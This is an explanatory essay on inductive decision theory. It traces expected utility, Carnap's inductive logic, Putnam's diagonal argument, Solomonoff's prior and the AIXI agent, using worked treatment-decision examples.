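# Inductive decision theory and decisions under uncertainty

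## Decisions, probabilities and the place of induction

An inductive decision theory is a method for choosing what to do based on past experience. Standard decision theory starts from a complete list of the ways the world might be, with a probability for each, whereas an inductive theory starts from a record of what has happened so far and must derive a choice from it. The name is not settled, and the exact phrase comes from one short forum post that sketches a way to predict other people's actions. A larger and older family of theories addresses the general problem of choosing from experience, under other names in philosophy, economics and computer science. One project listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, aimed to build a decision theory on a model of learning that combines probability updating with analogies to remembered cases and with general rules.

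Induction here means inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, Gilboa and Samuelson define it slightly more narrowly, as "the art of selecting theories based on observations". Their examples are an investor looking for trends in a market and an executive planning the next marketing campaign.

### The standard theory

Expected utility theory is the starting point both for the theories that extend it and for those that reject it. A state is a way the world might be, and the agent has no control over which state holds. An act is an option the agent can take, and an outcome is the result of an act in a given state. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat and sail the Caribbean for a year. The boat may or may not be seaworthy, and the person gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The utility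 of each outcome is a number for how good it would be.

| Act | Boat seaworthy (0.5) | Boat not seaworthy (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay in home town | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, with the probabilities of the states as weights:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s), summed over all states s.

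For the boat this gives 0.5 · 200 + 0.5 · 20 = 110, against 100 for staying at home, and the theory recommends the act with the higher figure. If the chance that the boat is seaworthy drops below 4/9, or about 44 per cent, the theory recommends staying at home instead.

In this example the probabilities and utilities were given. The American statistician Leonard Savage derived them from a person's preferences between acts. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a later edition of a 1954 book, treats an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state, and lays down seven postulates on how a rational person ranks such functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the main ones. The person can rank any two acts, and the ranking never runs in a circle. States in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to the choice between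 them, which Savage calls the sure-thing principle. The appeal of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs, and the size of a prize does not affect which event the person would rather stake it on. Two more technical conditions are that the person is not indifferent between all acts, and that the states divide so finely that changing the outcome in a small enough part of them never overturns a strict preference.

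Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey the postulates ranks acts as if by expected utility. Those preferences determine a unique set of probabilities, and they determine the utilities except for the choice of zero point and unit. The probabilities are inferred from choices between bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails evidently thinks heads more likely, and a rich enough set of such choices determines numerical probabilities.

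The sure-thing principle has attracted the most criticism. Maurice Allais devised a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a random draw from a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, the safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket, while the risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the safe option. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people switch to the risky one. This switch violates the principle because, in each choice, the changed tickets pay the same under both options. Savage made the same switch when he met Allais in Paris. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recounts that Savage revised his answers to agree with the axioms when he learned of the inconsistency.

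### What the theory leaves open

As that episode illustrates, Savage's theorem gives an agent a test of consistency but not a prior, meaning the probabilities the agent holds before seeing the evidence at hand.

In an example of Savage's, a person considers all thirty-two possible results of five coin tosses equally probable, but also thinks four or five heads more probable than heads on both of the first two tosses. These opinions are inconsistent, because if the results are equally probable, four or five heads has probability 6/32 and heads on the first two tosses has probability 8/32. The person could remove the inconsistency in infinitely many ways, and Savage concedes that his theory gives no guidance for choosing among them. He expects most readers to keep the opinion that all thirty-two results are equally probable, as he would himself.

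That repair affects learning. If all thirty-two results are equally probable, then after four heads in a row the probability of a fifth is still 1/2. A second person might start with even odds on whether the coin is fair or has heads on both sides. The usual way to learn from evidence in this framework is by conditioning, which sets the new probability of E, once F has happened, to the old probability of E and F together divided by the old probability of F. After four heads, the second person's probability that the coin has two heads rises from 1/2 to 16/17, and the probability of another head is 33/34. Both people are consistent and have seen the same tosses. Savage proves more generally that, for sequences in which only the number of successes matters and not their order, a person considers past results irrelevant to future ones if and only if they regarded the trials as independent from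 the start. A possibility that begins with probability zero also stays at zero whatever the evidence. The prior therefore determines whether a person can learn from experience and in which direction the evidence changes their probabilities.

Binmore regards this as the central gap. Savage's axioms require an agent's decisions to be consistent with each other, but consistent beliefs can be wildly inaccurate. Binmore observes that physicists keep using quantum theory and relativity, although the two conflict where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain. Physicists weigh consistency against accuracy, and Savage's formal theory doesn't include this trade-off. Binmore does find an informal account of priors behind the axioms. The agent makes snap judgments, works out what it would come to believe on learning this or that, looks for contradictions, and revises until none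 remain. The axioms apply only after these revisions. Savage thought the theory had a limited range because this procedure requires the agent to think through beforehand everything it might later learn.

The states raise a similar difficulty. Savage handles ignorance by adding more of them. In his best-known example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten, so there are two states. If the cook is also unsure whether one bad egg will spoil an omelet of six, there are four. Savage builds later choices into the acts in the same way, so that "break the egg into the bowl" becomes "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". If this is carried through, a person has only one decision to make, which is to choose a plan for the whole of life that covers every contingency. Savage sums up the approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", and calls its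 extreme form "utterly ridiculous", since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. The theory is therefore meant for "small worlds", simplified problems in which such planning is feasible. Savage admits that he has no criteria for choosing a suitable small world and relies on judgment and experience.

Savage shows that a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still produce the wrong probabilities. He imagines a man named Jones who can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The convertible is not a sure outcome, because its value depends on, among other things, whether Jones gets a long vacation somewhere warm. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the vacation has an even chance of happening, and the convertible is worth 3 units more than no car if it happens and 1 unit more if it does not. A ticket that pays a convertible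 only if the vacation happens is then worth 1.5 to Jones, and a ticket that pays one only if it does not is worth 0.5. An observer who treats "convertible" as an outcome of constant value would infer from these preferences that Jones gives the vacation a probability of 3/4, when the true figure is 1/2.

Savage states a condition that rules out such errors, but complains that nobody could verify it "without taking the grand world much too seriously". The grand world is the full problem with nothing omitted. Thoma reports a more relaxed standard from the philosopher James Joyce, under which an agent may rationally use a small world to the extent that it has good reason to believe the full problem would yield the same choice. That seems right as far as it goes, but the obvious source of such a reason is experience with earlier simplifications of the same kind, which is again induction.

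### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, drew the distinction between risk and uncertainty that economists still use. Risk covers cases in which the agent knows how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. Uncertainty covers cases in which no such distribution is available, generally because the situation is too nearly unique to be grouped with others. Usage varies, and Thoma applies "uncertainty" to any case in which the agent is not sure what will follow from its acts. "Knightian uncertainty" is less ambiguous when the narrower meaning matters.

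Savage's theorem seems to abolish the distinction between risk and uncertainty, because an agent who obeys the axioms acts on probabilities for all events, including unique ones. Knight partly anticipated this when he wrote that a person facing a single decision puts the opinion into the form of so many successes in so many trials and feels toward it as toward any other probability. But the theorem does not settle how good these probabilities are. Savage himself remarks that his postulates imply a person can state the probability that the next president will be a Democrat to any degree of accuracy, which plainly no one can do. He finds this vagueness more troubling than it would be in an ordinary scientific theory, because his theory is a code of consistency for the person who applies it and makes no predictions that could turn out roughly true.

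Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy, use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which models describe the forces at work, which probability distributions to put on the key variables, and how to value the possible outcomes. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, adds the acts that are or will become available and the outcomes they lead to. Here, an agent is under deep uncertainty when it does not know, or the parties cannot agree on, the probabilities, the possible outcomes or the available acts.

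Decision theorists usually respond to missing probabilities by relaxing the demand for a single precise prior. They might, for example, allow a set of probability functions or judge each act by its worst outcome. Helgeson's addition has some force against this response. Such rules require less of the agent's beliefs, but Helgeson points out that they still presuppose a finished table of acts, states and outcomes. The theoretical literature offers only limited advice on how to draw up that table.

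### Hume's problem

Knight's distinction depends on whether one can collect a group of similar instances, and deciding which instances are similar already goes beyond what one has observed. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what could justify going beyond observation in this way. Any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved will resemble the observed. Logic cannot prove this assumption, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change its course tomorrow. Experience cannot prove it either, because arguing that nature will stay uniform since it has been uniform so far relies on the same assumption.

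Knight accepts the predicament fairly calmly. He writes that "we judge the future by the past" and calls the uniformity of nature a dogma that thought and action presuppose. But he adds that uniformity alone would not be enough, because no two situations are alike in every respect. A finite mind also has to assume that things similar in some ways will behave similarly in certain others, and to group them differently for different purposes.

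Probability does not remove the problem, because the two people watching the coin assume different things about the tosses and the laws of probability favour neither assumption. A stronger theory might settle the matter by fixing, for every reasoner alike, how far given evidence supports a given conclusion. Savage calls views of this kind "necessary" and doubts that anyone can make one work, though he admits he has no strong argument against the possibility. Binmore judges that a complete theory of this kind would solve the problem of induction, which is a good reason to expect it to be hard to find.

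### Three questions for every theory

An agent has to act whether or not philosophers ever answer Hume, so it needs some working policy for learning from the past. Three questions bring out how the proposed policies differ:

- What must the agent have at the start?
- How does it carry past experience over to a new problem?
- What rule then picks the act?

Savage's agent must start with a complete list of states, acts and outcomes, a utility for each outcome and a prior over the states. It learns by conditioning the prior on what it observes, and it picks the act with the highest expected utility. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting the initial requirements, which a theory can reduce in two ways. Some theories keep expected utility as the rule of choice and derive the probabilities that Savage left to the agent, for instance from logical symmetries or the simplicity of competing hypotheses.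 Others replace expected utility. In *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, a book by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, the agent rates an act by how it turned out in similar past problems, and needs neither a list of states nor a prior.

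## Carnap's inductive logic as a guide to decisions

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to supply the probabilities that Savage left to the agent. From the early 1940s until his death in 1970, he worked on an inductive logic, a system of rules that fixes how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Deductive logic already covers the extremes, since evidence that entails a hypothesis gives it support 1 and evidence that rules it out gives it support 0. Carnap wanted a number for every case in between that depended only on the statements of the hypothesis and the evidence, not on the facts of the world or anyone's opinions. He called this number the degree of confirmation and distinguished it from the statistician's probability, a long-run relative frequency that people can learn only by observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that Carnap meant the system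 to be "a guide to life" as well as a tool for science.

### From support to action

A degree of confirmation does not by itself determine what to do. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap imagines an agent who has adopted an inductive logic and put all the available evidence into one statement, and he looks for a rule the agent can then use to choose an act. French (2015) lists the candidates in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*. Carnap rejected rules based on high probability, the greatest probability and estimates of unknown quantities, as well as two versions of a rule based on estimated gain.

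Simple cases show how some rules for acting on probabilities fail. An agent who treats every highly probable statement as certain will act as if no ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery will win, because each ticket is very likely to lose. An agent who acts on the most probable hypothesis will never insure a house, because in any given year it will probably not burn down. Acting on estimates can also lead to bad decisions. A caterer who thinks it equally likely that nobody or a hundred people will come estimates fifty guests, but dinner for fifty will be either too much or too little.

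Choosing the act with the highest estimated gain in money takes the stakes into account, but it treats every dollar as equally valuable. Carnap objected that people may reasonably refuse a favourable bet if it puts their life savings at risk. He drew on the view of the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Carnap finally accepted the rule of choosing the act with the highest estimated utility. This is the standard expected utility rule, except that the probability of each hypothesis h is c(h, e), its degree of confirmation on the total evidence e.

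Kaneko (2012), in *Belief in Causation*, adapts one of Carnap's examples, in which a bookseller considers ordering one copy of a book. Based on past experience, the chance of a buyer is 0.3. A sale would earn 100 euros after costs, and an unsold copy would lose 40. The estimated gain from ordering is 0.3 · 100 − 0.7 · 40 = 2 euros, so if utility is proportional to money at this scale, the bookseller should order the book.

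Hans Reichenbach, who took probabilities to be relative frequencies, disagreed with Carnap about what makes them useful for decisions. He thought an agent should wager that the frequency observed so far is close to the long-run one. The wager may fail, but if a long-run frequency exists, an agent who keeps updating the observed frequency will eventually come close to it. Carnap answered that an agent who must decide now can only estimate the long-run frequency, and that inductive logic supplies the estimate. As French recounts, Reichenbach complained in a 1949 letter that Carnap had not even tried to show that his probability was a good guide for action. The complaint has force, because a number may follow from definitions without giving anyone a reason to expect that acting on it will turn out well.

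### Where the numbers come from

Carnap begins with complete descriptions of a small world. For four patients who each recover or do not, there are sixteen such descriptions, one for each possible sequence of results. He requires every description to have a positive probability. He also requires symmetry, which means that swapping patients does not change the probability. Three recoveries and one failure must therefore have the same probability whichever patient fails to recover.

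Symmetry does not determine how to divide the probability among different numbers of recoveries. Giving all sixteen sequences equal weight prevents learning, as with the five coin tosses in the previous section, though it might look impartial. In 1950 Carnap proposed a different measure, c*, which gives equal weight to each possible number of recoveries and divides that weight evenly among the sequences with that number.

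| Recoveries among four patients | Number of sequences | Probability of each sequence, all equal | Probability of each sequence under c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

If the first three patients recover, the fourth patient's chance of recovery is still 1/2 under equal weights, but under c* it is 1/5 divided by (1/5 + 1/20), or 4/5. The measure favours uniform sequences from the start, and Carnap offered this bias as a replacement for the metaphysical principle that nature is uniform.

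In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap placed c* in a whole family of methods. The probability that the next individual has property i is

(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ).

In this formula, n is the number of individuals observed so far, n_i is the number of those with property i, and k is the number of mutually exclusive properties that an individual might have. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how slowly the agent learns. Before any observations, the formula gives 1/k. As n grows, it approaches the observed frequency n_i/n, and the larger λ is, the longer this takes. At λ = 0, the agent adopts the observed frequency and so becomes certain after a single case. As λ grows without limit, learning stops, as with equal weights on sequences.

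Setting λ = k turns the formula into (n_i + 1)/(n + k), which is the c* value. With two properties, this becomes (n_i + 1)/(n + 2), the rule of succession of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It gives the 4/5 above, since (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 4/5.

### Twenty patients

Suppose a doctor has seen 14 of 20 patients recover after a treatment and must decide whether to give it to the next one. Treating is worth +10 if the patient recovers and −20 otherwise, and not treating is worth 0. If p is the chance of recovery, treating has a higher expected value than not treating only when 10p − 20(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > 2/3.

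| λ | Chance of recovery | Expected utility of treating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14/20 = 0.700 | +1.00 | Treat |
| 2 | 15/22 = 0.682 | +0.45 | Treat |
| 4 | 16/24 = 0.667 | 0 | Either |
| 10 | 19/30 = 0.633 | −1.00 | Do not treat |

The evidence and the utilities are the same in every row, so the choice of λ decides the act. More data would make it matter less. If 140 of 200 patients had recovered, the doctor would refuse to treat only if λ were above 40. The choice of λ is therefore less of a problem for common decisions with long records, but it remains a problem for decisions with few precedents.

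### "Inductive Logic and Rational Decisions"

According to Kaneko, Carnap in his later years saw decision theory, more than natural science, as the main field for his logic. In "Inductive Logic and Rational Decisions" (1971), he presents inductive logic as the purely logical part of a theory of how people ought to choose, as distinct from an empirical account of how they do choose.

Work on betting in the 1950s had strengthened this connection. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, and later Carnap's colleague John Kemeny, proved that degrees of confirmation used as betting odds avoid a guaranteed loss if and only if they satisfy the axioms of probability. Abner Shimony proposed a stricter standard that also excludes any set of bets on which the agent might lose and cannot gain. Kemeny showed that, with finitely many possibilities, odds meet this standard exactly when every complete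 description has a positive probability. Carnap could therefore defend his basic axioms as conditions on sensible betting. The betting arguments don't determine the value of λ, however, because every positive value passes both tests.

Carnap's late work also separates credence, a person's degrees of belief at a given moment, from credibility, the starting measure that yields those beliefs given the evidence. He required symmetry only of credibility. A doctor who has learned that the next patient is unusually frail may rationally rate that patient's chances lower than another's. But Carnap thought that before there is any evidence about either patient, there could be no reason to treat them differently.

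### Wakker's derivation from choices

Carnap stated his conditions in terms of probabilities, which nobody can observe directly. In *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method*, Wakker restates them as conditions on choices. His agent is a doctor choosing between treatments whose monetary payoffs depend on the next patient's disease.

Inferring people's probabilities from their choices requires separating those probabilities from their attitudes to money. Suppose someone would accept $300,000 in exchange for a ticket that pays $1,000,000 if event A occurs, and the same amount for a ticket that pays $1,000,000 if A does not occur. If these prices are treated as betting rates, A and its opposite each have a probability of 0.3, which is impossible because the two must add up to 1. The person may simply think the two equally likely and dislike risk. Wakker therefore measures utility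 first, by finding improvements in payoff under one event that compensate for the same loss under another, and then infers the probabilities from choices.

Besides the requirements for expected utility itself, and the assumption that the doctor gives every disease some chance, his theorem has four conditions:

- New evidence about diseases does not change the utility of money.
- After another case of a disease, a bet that the next patient has it becomes more attractive.
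- The order of the cases makes no difference.
- A bet on one disease changes by the same amount whichever of the other diseases the doctor has just observed.

Wakker proves that a doctor's choices meet all these conditions if and only if the doctor maximises expected utility with probabilities from a version of Carnap's formula that allows unequal starting probabilities instead of 1/k. The choices also determine λ uniquely. For example, a doctor who gives a disease a probability of 1/3 before seeing any cases and 1/2 after one case of it has a λ of 3, and the same λ determines how the doctor's probabilities change with every later case.

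Wakker interprets λ as the size of an imaginary sample. Using λ = 10 for the twenty patients is like adding ten imaginary patients, of whom five recovered. λ should be larger when the doctor's prior information is reliable, and smaller when the past patients closely resemble the next one. This interpretation helps the doctor reason about the value of λ, which the theorem leaves to the doctor, much as Savage left the prior to the agent.

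Each condition on learning can fail. Drawing from a limited stock without replacement makes a repeat less likely, and causes that change over time make the order of cases matter. Poor nutrition might cause two of the diseases but not a third, so seeing one of the two should raise the probability of the other. The theorem also needs at least three possible diseases, because with only two the last condition rules nothing out, so it does not cover cases with just two outcomes, such as recovery and no recovery. Maher (2010) notes in *Explication of Inductive Probability* that Carnap's own derivation likewise needs an additional assumption when there are only two properties.

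### No unique λ

In 1952 Carnap treated an inductive method as an instrument that a person may replace, based on experience with it, "just as he changes a saw or an automobile". But he had already pointed out that, for any two methods, each works better than the other in some possible worlds. An agent who switches to the method with the better record therefore faces Hume's problem of induction again. Carnap later preferred to choose a method on theoretical grounds.

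One such ground might be to limit the worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed choosing the estimate whose largest expected error is as small as possible, which for two properties amounts to setting λ to the square root of n. With twenty patients, λ is then about 4.5 and the chance of recovery is 0.663, just too low to treat. Carnap tried to fit a version of this estimate into his system, but according to French, Savage wrote to him that a λ that varies with the sample size violates the system's own conditions. It does so because the probability of a series of outcomes then depends on their order. If the first patient's chance is 1/2, two recoveries followed by a failure have a probability of about 0.078, while a recovery, a failure and a recovery, in that order, have a probability of about 0.063.

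By the end of his life Carnap had worked through many examples and concluded that λ should be 1 or 2. Either value supports treating the twenty-first patient. Maher argues for 2. If every physical chance of recovery from 0 to 1 is initially equally plausible, then after s recoveries in s cases the probability of another is (s + 1)/(s + 2). With two equally probable properties, Carnap's formula gives the same result only if λ = 2. But Maher's argument assumes that all the chances are equally plausible, and someone who doubts that λ should be 2 has the same reason to doubt that assumption.

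A doctor inclined towards λ = 10 probably has a reason, such as disappointing results with similar drugs. Carnap required agents to use their total evidence, so those results belong in e and should not influence λ. But, as Maher concedes, Carnap never developed a system for cases with rich background evidence. In practice the doctor has to express that knowledge through λ or the starting probabilities, which again requires personal judgment.

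In *Inductive Logic*, Fitelson proposes treating degrees of support as relative to a stated probability model, much as velocity is relative to a frame of reference. On his proposal, choosing the model is not the logician's job. This keeps the logic objective, but an agent still needs a model to make a decision.

### Dependence on the chosen language

The formula counts properties, so its results depend on which properties the agent treats as basic. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue if nobody does. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the formula gives the next emerald the same high probability of being green as of being grue. But if nobody examines the next emerald until after that date, it will be grue only if it is blue.

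The same trick reverses the medical decision. Suppose a patient "grecovers" if they are treated this year and recover, or are treated later and don't recover. The 14 recoveries so far are also grecoveries. With λ = 2, the next patient's chance of grecovering is 0.682. If that patient is treated next year, this means a 0.682 chance of not recovering, and the expected utility of treatment falls from +0.45 to about −10.5.

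Carnap replied that the basic properties must all belong to one "modality", such as colour or shape, whereas grue mixes colour with time. He admitted that the notion of a modality needed further clarification. Maher thinks Carnap's examples are clear enough for readers of good will, which seems fair for emeralds. But the reply relies on a judgment about which classifications are natural, and the formula cannot supply that judgment.

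Ordinary ways of classifying outcomes can also change a decision. If the doctor divides recoveries into full and partial, there are three properties instead of two, and the starting probability of some kind of recovery rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With λ = 10, the next patient's probability of recovery rises from 0.633 to 0.689, and the doctor should now treat. Carnap's later system removes this effect by replacing 1/k with a separate starting probability for each property, so that splitting one property leaves the others unchanged. He suggested setting each probability equal to the share of a space of possible attributes that the property covers. If red fills a twentieth of the space of colours, it starts at 1/20, but there is no comparably obvious space for the outcomes of an illness.

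### Zero support for universal laws

Suppose all twenty patients had recovered. With λ = 2, the probability that the next m patients all recover is 21/(21 + m), which is 0.95 for one patient, 0.51 for twenty and 0.02 for a thousand. It approaches zero as m grows, so a law that covers infinitely many cases has probability zero on any finite amount of favourable evidence. Many critics have found this unacceptable, since scientists appear to give some laws considerable credence.

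Carnap answered that people who rely on a law usually need it to hold only in the next instance, and the probability of that can be high. This is enough for the doctor with one patient. It works less well for a regulator who is deciding for a million patients and cares greatly about a single failure, because even a perfect record in twenty cases gives almost no assurance about the whole group. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka later modified Carnap's system so that universal laws could start with positive probability and gain support from their instances. This fixes the defect for the laws the system can express. A wider problem remains, because Hilary Putnam showed that for any computable measure of Carnap's kind, the probability of some computable pattern never approaches 1, however many instances fit it.

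## Solomonoff's prior and the agent AIXI

Putnam's objection applies to every method of prediction that a computer could carry out, including Carnap's, whatever the value of λ. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed the theory that comes closest to escaping this objection. His theory replaces Carnap's symmetries with the lengths of computer programs.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In his 1963 essay *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic*, Putnam set out to show that no definition of degree of confirmation can match what a reasonably good inductive judge achieves without one. He required a method to eventually detect any pattern that a program could generate, since scientists can do so, and to be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. He then proved that no method meets both conditions.

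Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. The proof builds a sequence of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time. At each step, the method takes the sequence so far and gives a probability that the next symbol is 1. If that probability is above 1/2, the next symbol is 0, and otherwise it is 1. A program can generate this sequence by running the method and writing down the symbol that the method does not favour. Yet the method never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2, however long the sequence runs.

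Laplace's rule of succession, the case λ = 2 in Carnap's formula, shows how this works. The rule first gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so the sequence starts with 1. It then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the second symbol is 0. That brings the probability back to 1/2, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. The rule never detects this simple pattern because it counts symbols and ignores their order. An agent who used it to place even-money bets would be indifferent before every 1, but would bet on 1 before every 0 and lose. A cleverer method could detect the alternation, but the same recipe would produce a different sequence that defeats that method.

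Carnap answered that his published systems did not put individuals in any order. For systems that did, he would consider only laws of "finite span", in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam's example was a law that makes every prime-numbered position red, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. He may have been right, but a method limited to finite spans could not discover that pattern if it did occur, even though a scientist could.

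Putnam thought that scientists avoid the problem by proposing theories. They can list hypotheses in the order people propose them, and predict with the first one that fits the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, this procedure eventually settles on it. Sterkenburg replies that the comparison is uneven, because the procedure leaves open where the hypotheses come from. Once a program supplies them, the diagonal argument applies to the procedure too.

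### Weighing programs by length

Solomonoff published his theory in 1964, independently of Putnam. It meets Putnam's first condition but not the second. He treated every inductive problem as the problem of continuing a long string of symbols, and he based the probability of a string on the programs that produce it.

The definition starts from a reference machine, which is a universal computer, able to run any program written in 0s and 1s. The prior probability of a string x is

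M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

The sum leaves out programs that merely add unused bits to a shorter one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains M(x) intuitively as the chance that the machine's output will begin with x if someone writes its program by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions, in the spirit of Occam's razor. The probability that a 1 will follow x is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

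Suppose a doctor has treated six patients, of whom the first, third and fifth recovered. With 1 for a recovery, the record is 101010. Imagine that only three programs reproduce it, with these invented lengths:

| Program | Length | Weight | Seventh patient | Eighth patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate forever | 10 bits | 16/16,384 | Recovers | Does not recover |
| Alternate for six patients, then only failures | 13 bits | 2/16,384 | Does not recover | Does not recover |
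| Alternate for seven patients, then only recoveries | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | Recovers | Recovers |

The seventh patient's chance of recovery is (16 + 1)/19, or about 0.895. If treatment is again worth +10 when the patient recovers and −20 otherwise, its expected utility is about +6.8, so the doctor should treat. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/2 and an expected utility of −5. If the seventh patient does recover, the second program drops out and the other two keep their relative weights. The eighth patient's chance of recovery is then 1/17, so the doctor should not treat.

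A real machine has infinitely many programs that fit any record, but the reasoning is the same. The law "alternate forever" covers infinitely many cases and still starts with a positive probability, whereas Carnap's formula gives every such law a probability of zero.

### The bound on total error

Solomonoff proved that these predictions are accurate in the long run. Suppose the symbols come from some probabilistic rule that a program of b bits can describe. At each step, take the difference between the prior's probability of a 1 and the true probability, and square it. Solomonoff, in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the mid-1980s, gives the result that the expected total of these squares, over any number of steps, is less than

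b · ln √2, or about 0.35b.

If b is 100, the total stays below 35. So, on average, the predicted probability will be wrong by 0.1 or more on fewer than 3,500 occasions, even if the sequence runs forever. Solomonoff contrasts this with conventional statistics, where the total error keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of observations.

The main assumption is that a finite program describes the process behind the data. Many processes satisfy this, including random ones with computable probabilities, but the statistician Mark Schervish has remarked that nature, as far as he knows, is not bound by the limits on what statisticians can compute. The bound also doesn't limit how late errors can occur. A program that alternates for a million patients and then produces only failures can be only slightly longer than one that switches after six, because "a million" has a short description.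 A long run of successful predictions may therefore precede a bad one, which matters little to someone who makes thousands of small bets but a great deal to someone with one large decision to make.

### What incomputability costs

No program can calculate M(x) exactly, because some programs run forever without producing more output, and no general test can distinguish them from programs that are just slow. One can still approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that reproduces the data. This estimate never falls. But a prediction is a ratio of such quantities, so its estimate can rise or fall as the calculation continues, and nobody can tell how close it is to the final value.

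Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that this makes Putnam's argument apply again. An agent has to stop calculating at some point and act. If a program determines when to stop, the whole method is computable, and it fails on some computable sequence. If no program could determine when to stop, the agent has no procedure to follow.

Solomonoff saw incomputability as necessary for detecting every regularity, and he regarded his prior as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg finds this advice nearly empty, because any computable method counts as an approximation for a suitable choice of reference machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) finds a conflict between two common defences of the theory: that agents can use computable approximations, and that different versions of the prior come to agree as data accumulate. Computable approximations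 are subject to Putnam's argument, and two of them need not come to agree.

Sterkenburg also questions how much the preference for simplicity matters. Long-run reliability follows from giving every computable hypothesis some positive weight, and many weightings do that. The weights do affect how quickly the agent learns. Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty of −log₂ q after giving probability q to what then happens. The total penalty for a weighted mixture of hypotheses exceeds that of any one hypothesis by at most −log₂ w, where w is that hypothesis's starting weight. For a hypothesis with weight 2^(−10), the excess is at most 10 bits. Favouring short programs therefore speeds up learning if the world follows a short program and slows it down otherwise, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that the world follows a short program.

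### Choosing the reference machine

A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so the prior depends on the reference machine. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so changing machines lengthens the shortest program for a given output by at most the length of the translator. But a 20-bit translator can change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a million.

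A long enough record can make up for this, but a record of six patients is too short. Suppose that on another machine the second program in the table is 5 bits long instead of 13, and the others keep their lengths. Its weight becomes 512/16,384. The seventh patient's chance of recovery then falls from 0.895 to 17/529, or about 0.03, so the doctor should not treat. The choice of machine causes the same difficulty as the choice of λ.

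*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* recommends "natural" machines, roughly those that need only a short translator on some agreed machine. It concedes that no such agreement exists, and that looking for the most natural machine to agree on would be circular. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes Markus Müller's attempt to settle the question by giving more weight to machines that other machines can simulate with short translators. The calculation turned out to have no stable solution.

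### AIXI

Solomonoff's theory predicts a sequence that the agent merely watches. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent whose acts affect what it observes next, and he named this agent AIXI. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and then receives an observation together with a reward between 0 and 1. An environment here is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far and the latest act. AIXI makes its choices in three steps:

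1. **Mix.** Before any experience, AIXI gives every computable environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of its shortest description on the reference machine.
2. **Update.** After each turn, it multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability that environment gave to what just happened, and rescales the results. Environments that predicted well gain weight.
3. **Plan.** For each available act, it works out what might follow, which act would then be best, and so on to the end of its lifetime. It chooses the act with the highest expected total reward.

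The planning step satisfies the equation

V(h) = max over acts a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) · [r(e) + V(h, a, e)], summed over every possible result e.

Here h is the history so far, ξ is the weighted mixture of environments, r(e) is the reward in e, and V is the expected future reward, which is zero at the end of the agent's life. If the agent lives forever, later rewards count for less so that the total stays finite.

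AIXI applies expected utility theory with a particular prior. The states are the computable environments, the utility is the total reward, and the prior comes from description length. AIXI chooses between policies, which are rules that specify what to do after every possible history. Savage thought no person could make this kind of plan for a whole life, and AIXI can make one only because its definition assumes unlimited computing power.

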